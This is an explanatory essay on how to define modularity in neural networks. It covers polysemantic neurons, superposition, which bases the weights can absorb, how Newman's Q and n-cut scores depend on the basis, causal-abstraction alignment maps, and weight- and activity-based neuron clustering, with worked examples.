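# Defining modularity for neural networks with polysemantic neurons and arbitrary bases

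## What modules, neurons, features and bases are

A neural network is modular if it divides into parts that do separate work. Engineers build machines this way on purpose, and living things show the same pattern. A vertebrate's heart and liver, for example, each have their own job. Training adjusts a very large number of a network's weights until it performs well, but doesn't mark where one part ends and the next begins. Anyone looking for the parts must first decide what counts as one.

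As a starting point, a system can be defined as modular to the extent that one can describe it as a set of discrete modules that communicate more within themselves than with each other. This wording comes from a small group of researchers who set out in 2022, at the AI Safety Camp research programme, to prove that certain kinds of training produce modular networks. The definition doesn't specify what the modules consist of, which might be neurons, weights or something less obvious, or what communication is and how to measure it. Rival definitions differ mainly in how they specify these two things.

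Sun and Guyon (2023), in *Modularity in Deep Learning*, report that modularity has no universally agreed definition beyond the idea that a thing can be broken down into smaller things. Particular fields also require that modules interact little, have special functions, or can be reused elsewhere or swapped out. Without such requirements, every deep network is modular because it consists of layers. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, does count layers, and even single neurons, as "implicit" modules. Since modules of this kind are present by definition, the kind worth looking for is what Salatiello calls emergent modularity, which is structure that nobody designed and that appears during training.

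Even the link between modules and specialised functions is open to dispute. *The Generalist Brain Module* (2025) contrasts specialised expert modules with generalist modules, which a network repeats many times. A narrower definition is useful for taking a trained network apart, in which a module is a part that does a distinguishable piece of the computation and depends little on the other parts.

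### Little traffic, or few parts at a time

"Modular" also has two meanings that are easy to confuse. One is that little information passes between a system's parts. The alignment researcher John Wentworth uses the word this way in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021, posted as johnswentworth). On this account, a modular system has subsystems with low-dimensional interfaces, meaning that only a few numbers pass between them, however much goes on inside each.

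The other idea is that only a few parts work on any one input. Salatiello describes a typical modular model as a routing function, which picks modules for each input, followed by an aggregation function, which combines their outputs. With hard routing, only the selected modules run. Some large language models contain such layers. The Switch Transformer, one of Salatiello's examples, sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a single "expert" subnetwork.

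A network can have separate parts without using them sparsely, and vice versa. Two halves of a network might exchange no information even though both run on every input. Another network might use only three of its hundred parts on each input, while those three exchange a lot of information. The first-pass definition concerns how much information the parts exchange, so evidence that a network uses its parts sparsely does not show that they are separate.

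### Neurons, bases and features

A network computes in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For any one input, the outputs of a layer's neurons form the layer's activation vector, a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A basis is the set of coordinate directions used to write such a vector as a list of numbers. The neuron basis has one direction per neuron.

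A feature is a variable that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve in an image. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In*, an essay on image classifiers, that features correspond to directions in activation space, or linear combinations of the neurons in a layer. When several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

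Features are harder to define. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which would include mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second allows only properties that humans understand, which excludes any that a network has learned but people have not discovered. The paper's working definition is the third, a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, which it describes as slightly circular.

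Sometimes a feature lies along a single neuron's axis. Olah and colleagues found neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that each detect curves of one orientation, and supported this with seven lines of evidence. Other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to excite it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts rather than a subtle property that the three share.

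If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 possible links between meanings, and its size does not show which of them matter. Any tally of the connections between two groups of such neurons is ambiguous for the same reason.

Neurons with a single clear meaning seem to be rare in language models. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on terminology, cites an attempt to explain the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an early language model, with short descriptions written by GPT-4. The descriptions captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, under 2 per cent. Some of the others may still have a single meaning. As a commenter on the essay points out, a direction that tracked entropy would look like a jumble to an observer who had never studied thermodynamics.

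One possible reason for polysemantic neurons is that the axes do not line up with the network's features. Elhage and colleagues use an example to explain why the coordinates of a word embedding (the vector that stands for a word) have no particular meaning. Multiplying the embedding by an invertible matrix *M* and applying the inverse of *M* to the weights that follow changes the numbers on every axis, but the network still computes exactly the same function. A change of weights that preserves the input-output function is called a reparameterisation.

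The same freedom does not exist where a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, because rotating the vector beforehand changes which values the ReLU sets to zero. They call the neuron basis in this case "privileged". The architecture makes features more likely to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives an example of misalignment. The product *xy* equals (*x* + *y*)²/4 − (*x* − *y*)²/4, so a one-layer ReLU network can approximate multiplication by approximating two squares and subtracting. An observer who varied *x* and *y* one at a time would find neurons that respond to both, and might well call them polysemantic. But the problem has only two dimensions, and the network represents only two quantities, *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees aligns them with these quantities, and each neuron then responds to only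 one of them.

### Superposition

When a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, no rotation can give each feature its own axis. Olah and colleagues suspected in 2020 that superposition was behind polysemantic neurons. A minimal example has two neurons and three features, A, B and C. Each feature is an arrow of length one from the origin, with the arrows 120 degrees apart and A along the first neuron's axis. To measure how strongly a feature is present, the next layer takes the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's arrow, which gives how far the vector extends in the arrow's direction.

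If only A is present, at strength 1, the reading for A is 1 and the readings for B and C are each −½. These false readings are called interference. A ReLU removes them here because they are negative. If A and B are both present, their readings are each ½, half the correct value. If all three are present, their arrows cancel and the layer holds zero, the same as when none are present.

The scheme therefore helps only when features are sparse, meaning they are seldom present together. Elhage and colleagues found the same dependence on sparsity when they trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when features were dense, but represented all five when they were very sparse. Wide layers can represent far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space of *n* dimensions can grow exponentially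 with *n*, even though only *n* directions can be mutually perpendicular.

In the neuron basis of the three-arrow picture, the first neuron takes the values 1, −½ and −½ for A, B and C, and the second takes 0, 0.87 and −0.87. The first neuron mixes all three features and the second mixes two. Rotating the axes changes the mixture but cannot give each feature its own axis, because there are three features and only two axes.

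Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is one possible explanation for it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two, but acknowledges that superposition probably accounts for a substantial share of the polysemanticity researchers see, and that the paper does not demonstrate the alternatives in real models.

Neither fact shows whether a network is modular. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue that researchers have conflated a lack of speciality in individual neurons with a lack of modules in the network's computation. A rotation can spread two independent computations over every neuron in a layer without making them any less independent.

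### Four families of definition

Definitions of a module fall into four families, according to what they take separation to be.

- **Structural:** a module is a group with strong connections inside and weak ones to the rest, which *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) judges against the strength that random wiring would give.
- **Functional:** a module is a group whose members respond alike or serve the same task, and *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) computes such groupings from correlations between neurons' activities.
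- **Causal:** a module is a part whose removal or alteration impairs one function and spares others, ideally in both directions, a standard that Saha and colleagues take over from the study of brain damage.
- **Information-theoretic:** modules are parts that exchange few bits with one another, the approach that the 2022 group favoured and for which it sketched a measure.

Structural and functional definitions can divide the same network differently. Two unconnected neurons may respond alike because they receive the same input, so a functional definition would group them together, while a structural one might not. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) notes that work on biological networks often assumes that structural modularity is enough for functional modularity, and that recent work has challenged this assumption. It suggests that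 structural modularity leads to functional modularity only if signal paths spanning several connections also respect the boundaries between modules.

### Why a theorem needs the definition first

The 2022 group wanted a definition of modularity to use in selection theorems, which are results about the internal structures that a selection process will favour across a broad class of environments. johnswentworth (2021) had proposed searching for such results in *Selection Theorems*. The process may be natural selection, the training of a neural network or competition between firms. Coherence theorems are an existing example. They show that an agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility if its strategy is not dominated, meaning that no alternative does at least as well in every case and better in some.

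A selection theorem for modularity would concern a system's internal structure. In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, johnswentworth asks whether evolved agents have separate modules for their goals, their models of the world and their search for plans. If trained systems reliably had these modules, someone who wanted to know a system's goals could look for them in its goal module.

In 2021 he knew of simulations in which goals that changed in a modular way produced modular systems, but of no general theorem. The simulation evidence is also uncertain. When the 2022 group tried to repeat a well-known neural-network experiment of this type from 2005, its networks were not modular under either fixed or changing goals, though the group had simplified parts of the original procedure.

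A proof applies only to the quantities it defines, which may not capture the property of interest. For example, correlation does not capture every form of dependence. If *x* is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, *x* and *x*² have zero correlation, even though *x* determines *x*². A proof that training drives the correlation between two groups of neurons to zero would therefore not show whether one group computes everything it does from the other. Similarly, if the network's working parts do not consist of neurons, a proof that training weakens the connections between groups of neurons would not show that it weakens the connections between those parts.

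The 2022 group treated modules as groups of neurons, and planned to measure modularity by searching for the division of the neurons that let the least information pass between groups. By the end, the researchers doubted this choice. They took polysemantic neurons as a sign that the neuron basis may not be the best description of what a network computes, and that grouping neurons gave too much weight to the physical wiring. They considered defining modules as subspaces instead, which would allow directions that don't line up with individual neurons, but they said this idea was in its infancy.

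Subspaces work for the multiplication network, where rotating the axes separates the two quantities, but not for the three arrows. B and C together span the whole sheet of paper, so any subspace that contains both also contains A.

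## The tests a definition of modularity has to pass

Neurons and subspaces are two ways to describe the same activations, and a network can look very different in each. Before choosing between them, we need to know which differences between networks are differences in computation. If two networks differ only in the coordinates used to write them, a definition of modularity that gives them different scores is measuring the choice of coordinates.

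A change of coordinates leaves the network's function intact only where the neighbouring weights can compensate for it, so how far the coordinates can change varies within a network.

### Where the basis is arbitrary

The choice of basis between two linear maps, *A* followed by *B*, is as free as it is for word embeddings. For any invertible matrix *M*, we can replace *A* with *MA* and *B* with *BM*⁻¹ without changing the result, because *BM*⁻¹*MA* = *BA*. *M* can rotate the hidden axes, stretch them or tilt them towards one another.

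Language models contain arbitrary bases of this kind. Most are transformers, which alternate attention blocks, where information moves between tokens, with feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. An attention block has several heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies a token's vector by a value matrix *W*_V and later by an output matrix *W*_O. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel et al., 2024) points out that these matrices affect the network's output only through their product *W*_O*W*_V. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi et al., 2025) notes the same about the query and key matrices, whose product determines how much one token attends to another. The basis between the two matrices in either pair can change without changing their product, so a single coordinate there has no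 meaning of its own.

A ReLU between the two maps removes most of this freedom. Reordering the neurons still leaves the output unchanged, as long as their weights move with them. So does multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, because ReLU(10*z*) = 10 × ReLU(*z*). A negative number doesn't work, and in general neither does a rotation. With GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, Theus and colleagues allow only reordering. They also describe a way of splitting one ReLU neuron into two, using the fact that ReLU(*z*) = ReLU(0.3*z*) + ReLU(0.7*z*), so even the number of neurons depends partly on how the network is described.

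The residual stream of a transformer, the vector that runs from the first block to the last and to which each block adds its output, is harder to classify. Before a block uses the vector, a normalisation step rescales it. In many recent models this step is RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared coordinate) and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called its gain. An older version, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average coordinate from every coordinate.

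A rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so RMSNorm divides by the same number before and after it. The network's function stays the same if every matrix that writes to the stream applies the rotation and every matrix that reads from it applies the reverse. *ARO* (2026) explains that all these matrices must share one rotation because every block adds to the same vector.

The gains restrict which rotations and reflections are allowed, because they act on each coordinate separately. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that if the gains stay where they are, only reordering the coordinates and flipping the signs of some of them are allowed. The proof assumes that no two coordinates have equal gains in every normalisation layer, and Sweeney found no such pair in five public models. LayerNorm also allows reordering, but it allows sign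 flips only if all the coordinates flip together, because flipping some alone would change their average. Random changes of the permitted kinds altered the outputs of seven models by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error. Independent sign flips in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, altered its outputs by 105.8.

But the next weight matrix can absorb the gains, because multiplying each coordinate by a fixed number is a linear map. Every gain is then 1, and the stream can be rotated or reflected in any way, with matching changes to the weights, without changing the network's output. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running models at low numerical precision, relies on absorbing the gains this way. LayerNorm needs another step because it also subtracts the average. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this subtraction singles out the direction in which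 all coordinates are equal. *SliceGPT* (2024) moves the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream, which turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm.

Even then, the residual stream allows fewer changes of basis than the space between two linear maps. *DOTResize* (2025) notes that general invertible matrices do not pass through RMSNorm unchanged. Stretching one axis changes a vector's length by an amount that depends on its direction, so no fixed matrix can undo this afterwards. Stretching all axes equally is harmless because RMSNorm's division cancels it, as *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) shows.

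| Place in the network | Changes the weights can absorb | Is the basis arbitrary? |
|---|---|---|
| Between two linear maps | Any invertible matrix | Yes |
| ReLU layer | Reordering, positive rescaling of each neuron | No |
| GELU layer | Reordering | No |
| Residual stream, RMSNorm with gains in place | Reordering, sign flips | No |
| Residual stream, LayerNorm with gains in place | Reordering, one sign flip for all coordinates | No |
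| Residual stream, after the weights absorb the gains and any mean subtraction | Any rotation or reflection | Yes, but lengths and angles are fixed |

For the residual stream, the last row is the one that matters to a definition of modules. A gain has the same effect whether it is in the normalisation step or the next matrix, so the definition should not depend on its location. The feed-forward neurons in the same model differ from the stream. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves that a transformer block can work on a rotated stream while its feed-forward neurons only change order. The block's input matrix reverses the rotation before the nonlinearity acts, so the neurons receive the same numbers as before.

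These freedoms hold for every possible input. A particular dataset may allow more, and some optimisers and activation functions favour the neuron axes.

### The two-path network

A small example shows how a standard measure goes wrong when it ignores these freedoms. Newman's *Q*, named after the physicist Mark Newman, is a widely used score for dividing a graph into groups. It compares the connections inside the groups with those that random wiring would give:

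*Q* = (1/2*m*) Σ [*A*ᵥ𝓌 − *k*ᵥ*k*𝓌/2*m*] δ(*c*ᵥ, *c*𝓌)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of nodes *v* and *w*. *A*ᵥ𝓌 is the strength of the edge between them, *k*ᵥ is the degree of *v* (the total strength of the edges that meet there), and *m* is the total strength of all edges. The last factor is 1 if the two nodes are in the same group and 0 otherwise. *Q* is easier to calculate as a sum over groups, where each group contributes the fraction of the total edge strength that lies inside it minus the square of its fraction of the total degree. A graph's score is the highest *Q* that any division of its nodes into groups achieves.

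To apply *Q* to a neural network, one has to turn the network into a graph. A simple way is to treat each input, hidden unit and output as a node, and each weight as an edge whose strength is the weight's absolute value.

The two-path network has inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, two hidden units with no nonlinearity, and outputs *y*₁ and *y*₂. The first hidden unit copies *x*₁ and passes it to *y*₁, and the second does the same for *x*₂ and *y*₂. The network has four edges of strength 1, so *m* = 4. The hidden units have degree 2 and the other nodes have degree 1, which makes 8 in total. If each path is a group, each contains 2 of the 4 units of edge strength and 4 of the 8 units of degree:

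*Q* = 2 × [2/4 − (4/8)²] = 2 × [0.5 − 0.25] = 0.5

Now rotate the hidden layer by 45 degrees:

*h*₁ = 0.707(*x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = 0.707(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

The next layer undoes the rotation:

*y*₁ = 0.707(*h*₁ + *h*₂) = *x*₁, *y*₂ = 0.707(*h*₂ − *h*₁) = *x*₂

The network computes the same function, but it now has eight weights, each of size 0.707. Each of the original groups contains 2 of the 8 equal edges and half of the total degree, so the score is 2 × [2/8 − (1/2)²] = 0.

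No other division does better. A group with *a* hidden units and *b* inputs or outputs contains *ab* of the 8 edges. Each hidden unit has 4 edges and each input or output has 2, and the total over all nodes is 16. The group therefore contributes

*ab*/8 − ((4*a* + 2*b*)/16)² = −(2*a* − *b*)²/64

A square is never negative, so no group can contribute more than 0. A network with two completely separate paths therefore has no modular structure by this measure.

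A ReLU on the hidden units would rule out the rotation, but *Q* would still depend on arbitrary choices. Multiplying the weight into the first hidden unit of the original network by 10 and dividing the weight out of it by 10 leaves the function unchanged. But the first path then has 10.1 of the 12.1 units of edge strength, and the score for the two paths falls from 0.5 to 0.28.

*Q* can also be too generous. Keep the first layer of the original network, without a ReLU, and let the second layer mix the hidden units:

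*y*₁ = 0.707(*h*₁ − *h*₂), *y*₂ = 0.707(*h*₁ + *h*₂)

Each output now depends equally on both inputs. Yet grouping *x*₁, *h*₁ and *y*₁ together, and *x*₂, *h*₂ and *y*₂ together, gives a score of 0.21, because about 71 per cent of the edge strength lies inside the groups, compared with the 50 per cent that random wiring would give. This score is higher than that of the rotated two-path network, which does not mix the inputs overall.

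### Too much freedom

One repair is to search over all allowed coordinates and keep the best score, which would bring the two-path network back to at least 0.5. But it is hard to decide which coordinates to allow. If the search may rotate the outputs as well as the hidden layer, it can turn the mixing network into two separate paths. Every linear network would then count as perfectly modular, because suitable rotations of the inputs and outputs make any square matrix diagonal (the singular value decomposition). Rotating the outputs also changes what is being measured, since a network's outputs normally have fixed meanings.

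Nonlinear changes of coordinates allow much more. The clearest demonstration comes from research on causal abstraction, a framework for deciding whether a network implements a particular algorithm. For example, a network might look at four objects and judge whether the first two match, whether the last two match, and whether those two answers agree. One algorithm computes the first two answers separately and then compares them. A network that implements this algorithm would have two parts with distinguishable jobs, so a claim that a network implements it is also a claim about modules.

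The test swaps intermediate values between two runs. Suppose a base input has two matching pairs, so the correct output is "yes", and a source input has a first pair that does not match. If we run the algorithm on the base input but replace its result for the first pair with the result from the source input, the output becomes "no". We then make the same swap in the network, running it on the base input and replacing the part of the hidden layer that supposedly holds this result with its value from the source run. Interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of such swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

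Usually nobody knows which part of the hidden layer to copy, so researchers train an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites the hidden layer in new coordinates. They swap some of the new coordinates, then apply the inverse map to return to the old ones. The swapped parts are neurons if the map leaves the layer unchanged, and directions or subspaces if it is a rotation. Most work uses linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them.

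Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
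- In every layer, each possible output has at least one activation vector that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

An unrestricted map can treat every input as a special case. Each activation vector still identifies its input, so the map can compute the algorithm's output and move the altered vector to wherever the network will produce that output. The algorithm's structure comes from the map, and the network need not have any of it. The paper itself calls this a form of extreme overfitting.

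Sutter and colleagues trained some of these maps, because a proof that they exist doesn't show that anyone could find them. On the matching task, in a small three-layer network, rotations worked well in the early layers and much less well in the third, which seemed to show where the network held the two answers. That pattern disappeared with nonlinear maps, which were nearly perfectly accurate in every layer. Nonlinear maps also reached over 80 per cent accuracy on a network with random weights, where guessing yes or no would be right about half the time.

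The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on completing sentences in which two people appear and one gives something to the other. For example, the correct completion of "Ann and Bob were at the bar. Bob gave it to" is "Ann". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Nonlinear maps reached 100 per cent on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The problem therefore also occurs in models that the theorem doesn't cover, since the theorem assumes that the network solves the task.

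They also followed the largest of these models through training. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but the most complex map was nearly perfect at every step. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, though they concede that they cannot turn this intuition into an argument. The dilemma in the paper's title is that linear maps may miss real structure, while nonlinear ones may find structure that isn't there, and there is no principle for choosing how complex a map should be.

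### Replies to the dilemma

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the theorem but argues that it is less damaging than it seems. It holds that a match under any map is enough for a network to implement an algorithm in a minimal sense, but not for the algorithm to explain what the network does. A good explanation should also predict behaviour on new inputs. For example, a child who solves the matching task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the answers should also be able to solve it with arrows. A map tailored to one set of inputs gives no reason to expect the algorithm to predict behaviour on others.

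One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports the reply. When the names in the test sentences were different from those in training, the nonlinear map had low accuracy. The maps had passed a test on new examples of the same kind, so that test was not enough to expose the problem. The reply's further claim that the maps were very hard to learn is less convincing. This was true for an algorithm that copies the first object, where accuracy stayed at around 50 per cent, but not for the two that compare pairs.

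Another response is to restrict the alignment map. Applying an alignment map and then its inverse leaves the network's function unchanged, just as a reparameterisation does. However, the neighbouring weights can absorb a suitable linear map, but generally not a nonlinear one. This suggests allowing only the changes of coordinates that the weights can absorb. That would permit rotations of the residual stream and rule out the maps that matched algorithms to random networks.

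The limit is useful but not sufficient. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even linear maps can link unrelated parts of a network. Suppose we add a neuron to a language model that is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. It has no outgoing weights, so it affects nothing. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. We then treat the diagonal between these two directions as a single feature, and copy its value from a sentence about a woman to one about a man. The sentences differ by 2 along the gender axis and not at all along the verb axis, but copying the diagonal value moves the activation vector by 1 along each axis. If the change along the verb axis is large enough, gender appears to control the verb's number.

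The same paper finds a less artificial case in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that gets 99.1 per cent of two-digit additions right. Earlier work using rotations had failed to find a "carry the one" variable in it. Using a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates, the researchers found a direction that changed the tens digit as a carry would. When they removed those two dimensions, the model still got 98.8 per cent right, against an average of 99.1 per cent after removing two random dimensions. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't use them to add, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. A swap therefore shows that one can control the network through some part of it, but not that the network uses that part when nobody intervenes.

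*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree under every corresponding intervention without the match showing where the network represents each variable. Constructive abstraction, a stricter notion, also requires dividing the network's variables into separate blocks, one for each variable of the algorithm, with any remaining variables left over. A definition of modules needs this division because the blocks are the candidate modules.

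### A checklist

Together, these examples and a few requirements that the 2022 group proposed give five tests for a definition of modularity.

1. **The answer stays the same when the weights change but the function does not.** The table above gives the changes that each place allows. *Q* fails in linear and ReLU layers alike. Bushnaq and colleagues aim to solve the problem at its source, by finding a representation of the network that is the same for all equivalent settings of its weights.

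2. **Unused weights do not count.** Suppose the inputs of the two-path network lie between −1 and 1. Add a ReLU unit with weights of 1 from both inputs and to both outputs, and a bias of −10. Its total input is never above −8, so it never becomes active. But the new edges reduce the score for the two paths to 0.22, whichever path the unit joins. Weights can also be active and still have no effect, if two connections always cancel each other out.

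3. **Known cases come out right.** The two-path network should count as modular in any hidden basis, and the mixing network should not count as two separate input-output paths. A definition also has to deal with the division that puts the whole network in one module. No information passes between modules in that case, because there is only one, so a measure based only on traffic would give it a perfect score. *Q* gives it 0.

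4. **Random networks fail.** Training has not yet given them parts with separate jobs, so a high score must come from the method. Some will score well by luck when a search tries many divisions, which is why the 2022 group used a version of *Q* that corrects for the average score of random wiring. A search over coordinates needs the same control. The more coordinates it can try, the higher random networks will score, so the freedom that helps a definition pass the first test can make it fail this one.

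5. **Modules can contain modules.** A body divides into organs and an organ into cells, and neither division is the only correct one. It should be possible to apply the definition again inside each module, and to stop when there is nothing left to divide. *Q* manages this in the original two-path network. Within a single path, which is just three nodes in a row, every further division scores below 0.

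## Grouping neurons by their weights or activity

The most direct way to look for modules is to sort neurons into groups. The procedure has four steps, and each involves a choice.

1. Measure how closely each pair of neurons is related, which gives a graph or a table of similarities. Two neurons might count as related because a large weight connects them, because they respond to the same inputs, or because they affect the same outputs.
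2. Cluster the neurons so that relations are strong within groups and weak between them. This takes a score to optimise and a decision about how many groups to allow.
3. Compare the score with a baseline, such as an untrained network or the trained network with its weights shuffled.
4. Ablate each group, which means removing it or fixing its activity, and see which of the network's abilities suffer. The researcher has to choose how to disable a group and what to compare the damage with, such as the damage from removing a random group of the same size.

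The first three steps only propose candidate modules, and the fourth tests whether they perform separate functions. Much of the evidence dates from 2020 to 2022 and comes from networks that are tiny by current standards, so it is more useful as a history of the method than as a description of today's models.

### Clustering the weights

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues applied the first three steps to image classifiers, using only the weights. They turned each network into a graph with neurons as nodes and absolute weights on the edges, as in the two-path example. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, each node is a channel, meaning all the neurons that apply the same filter.

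To score a division into groups *X*₁ to *X*ₖ, they used the normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σ *W*(*X*ᵢ, rest) / vol(*X*ᵢ)

*W*(*X*ᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the edges that leave group *i*, and vol(*X*ᵢ) is the total degree of its neurons. Each term is roughly the fraction of a group's edge strength that leads out of the group. The n-cut is 0 if no edges run between groups, and dividing it by *k* gives the average of these fractions.

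Finding the division with the lowest n-cut takes too long in large graphs, so they approximated it with spectral clustering. This method calculates the first *k* eigenvectors of a matrix built from the graph, uses them to give each neuron *k* coordinates, and groups neurons whose coordinates are close together. They set *k* to 12.

For the baseline, they shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and clustered each result. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the weights but destroys their arrangement. The comparison matters because a layer with a few large weights and many small ones can be easy to divide into clusters no matter how the weights are arranged.

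The table gives average n-cuts for networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Pruning removes 90 per cent of the weights. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, and an L1 penalty discourages large weights by adding the sum of all weights' absolute values to the error that training minimises.

| Training | Trained networks | Shuffled versions | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles |
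|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 penalty and pruning | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |

The effect in the first three rows is consistent but small. Even with dropout and pruning, about 70 per cent of a typical group's edge strength (8.35/12) leads out of the group, compared with 77 per cent after shuffling. Groups so strongly connected to the rest of the network do not look like largely independent parts.

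The result also varies with the training method. Networks trained with an L1 penalty were much harder to divide than their shuffled versions. With an L2 penalty, which penalises squared weights, some networks had n-cuts near zero because small groups of neurons had separated from the rest. The researchers thought these scores revealed little about the bulk of the network, so they retrained until the score was well above zero. Small convolutional networks were mostly no easier to divide than their shuffled versions. Six large classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, were all easier to divide than theirs, but sometimes only slightly. Inception-V3, for example, had an n-cut of 2.91, against 2.94 for its shuffled versions.

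The result also depends on the number of groups. With 4, 7 or 10 groups, nearly all the pruned networks that Filan and colleagues tested were more clusterable than every shuffled version, but with two groups, none of the 40 were.

They suspected that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they made images of two digits side by side. In one dataset the two digits were always the same, and the network had to name the digit. In the other the digits were random, and the network had to add them modulo 10, which lets it process each half separately before combining the results. After pruning, networks trained on the addition task had an average n-cut of 8.46, compared with 9.18 for their shuffles. The gap was much smaller for the digit-naming task, 8.92 compared with 9.04.

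A second test, however, gave evidence against the idea that parts of a network specialise in different kinds of input. If they did, networks trained on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines should be more clustered than networks trained on either kind alone, but their clustering fell between the two.

Learning seems to contribute to clusterability. Networks that failed to learn a set of random images with random labels were no more clusterable than their shuffled versions, while all ten networks that memorised a smaller set were more clusterable than theirs. But this doesn't show that the clusters have separate functions.

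The weights alone aren't enough to determine that. The n-cut doesn't use the data or the biases, the constants that neurons add to their inputs, so like *Q* it counts the edges of neurons that never activate. It also depends on the basis. Rotating the hidden layer of the two-path network raises the n-cut from 0 to 1, the value for random wiring, without changing the function the network computes.

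*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) extended this work to the fourth step. The researchers lesioned the clusters, compared the effects with those of lesioning random groups of neurons, and found evidence of specialisation in a range of networks. However, a group can be important because many functions depend on it, and such a group fails the causal definition.

### What neurons encode and what they affect

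Instead of inferring function from the weights, one can group neurons by what they do. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared two ways of doing this. Upstream similarity concerns how neurons respond to inputs, and downstream similarity concerns how they influence the output. They used two basic measures of each:

| Measure | Two neurons are similar if | Kind |
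|---|---|---|
| Covariance | Their activities vary together across inputs, in the same or opposite directions | Upstream |
| Input sensitivity | The same small changes to the input affect both | Upstream |
| Output sensitivity | Small changes to either affect the same outputs | Downstream |
| Loss Hessian, ∂²*L*/∂*h*ᵢ∂*h*ⱼ | The effect of one neuron's activity on the network's error depends on the other's | Downstream |

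In the last measure, *L* is the error and *h*ᵢ is the activity of neuron *i*. Each measure also has a normalised version, making eight in all. The normalised version divides the similarity *S*ᵢⱼ by √(*S*ᵢᵢ*S*ⱼⱼ) so that a few highly variable neurons do not dominate.

They trained 270 networks on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, using different amounts of dropout and different weight penalties. They discarded 21 networks with accuracy below 80 per cent, then searched each hidden layer of the rest for the grouping with the highest *Q*, a search that does not require fixing the number of groups in advance. They did the same for 500 untrained networks.

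The upstream measures usually gave similar groups of neurons to one another, as did the downstream measures, but the upstream groups differed from the downstream ones. This mismatch was slightly larger in the untrained networks, so training did not cause it.

Such a mismatch can arise in a layer of four neurons. Neurons *a* and *b* copy an input *x*₁, while *c* and *d* copy an independent input *x*₂. The outputs are *y*₁ = *a* + *c* and *y*₂ = *b* − *d*. The upstream measures group *a* with *b* and *c* with *d*, because each pair carries the same information. Output sensitivity groups *a* with *c* and *b* with *d*, because each pair contributes to the same output. Both groupings have a *Q* of 0.5, so *Q* gives no reason to prefer either.

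The weights don't favor either grouping. The network's eight edges form the ring *x*₁–*a*–*y*₁–*c*–*x*₂–*d*–*y*₂–*b*–*x*₁. Cutting the ring in half gives one grouping or the other, depending on where the cuts fall, and the n-cut is 0.5 either way. To call one of these groupings the modules, we first have to decide whether a module is defined by what it encodes or by what it affects.

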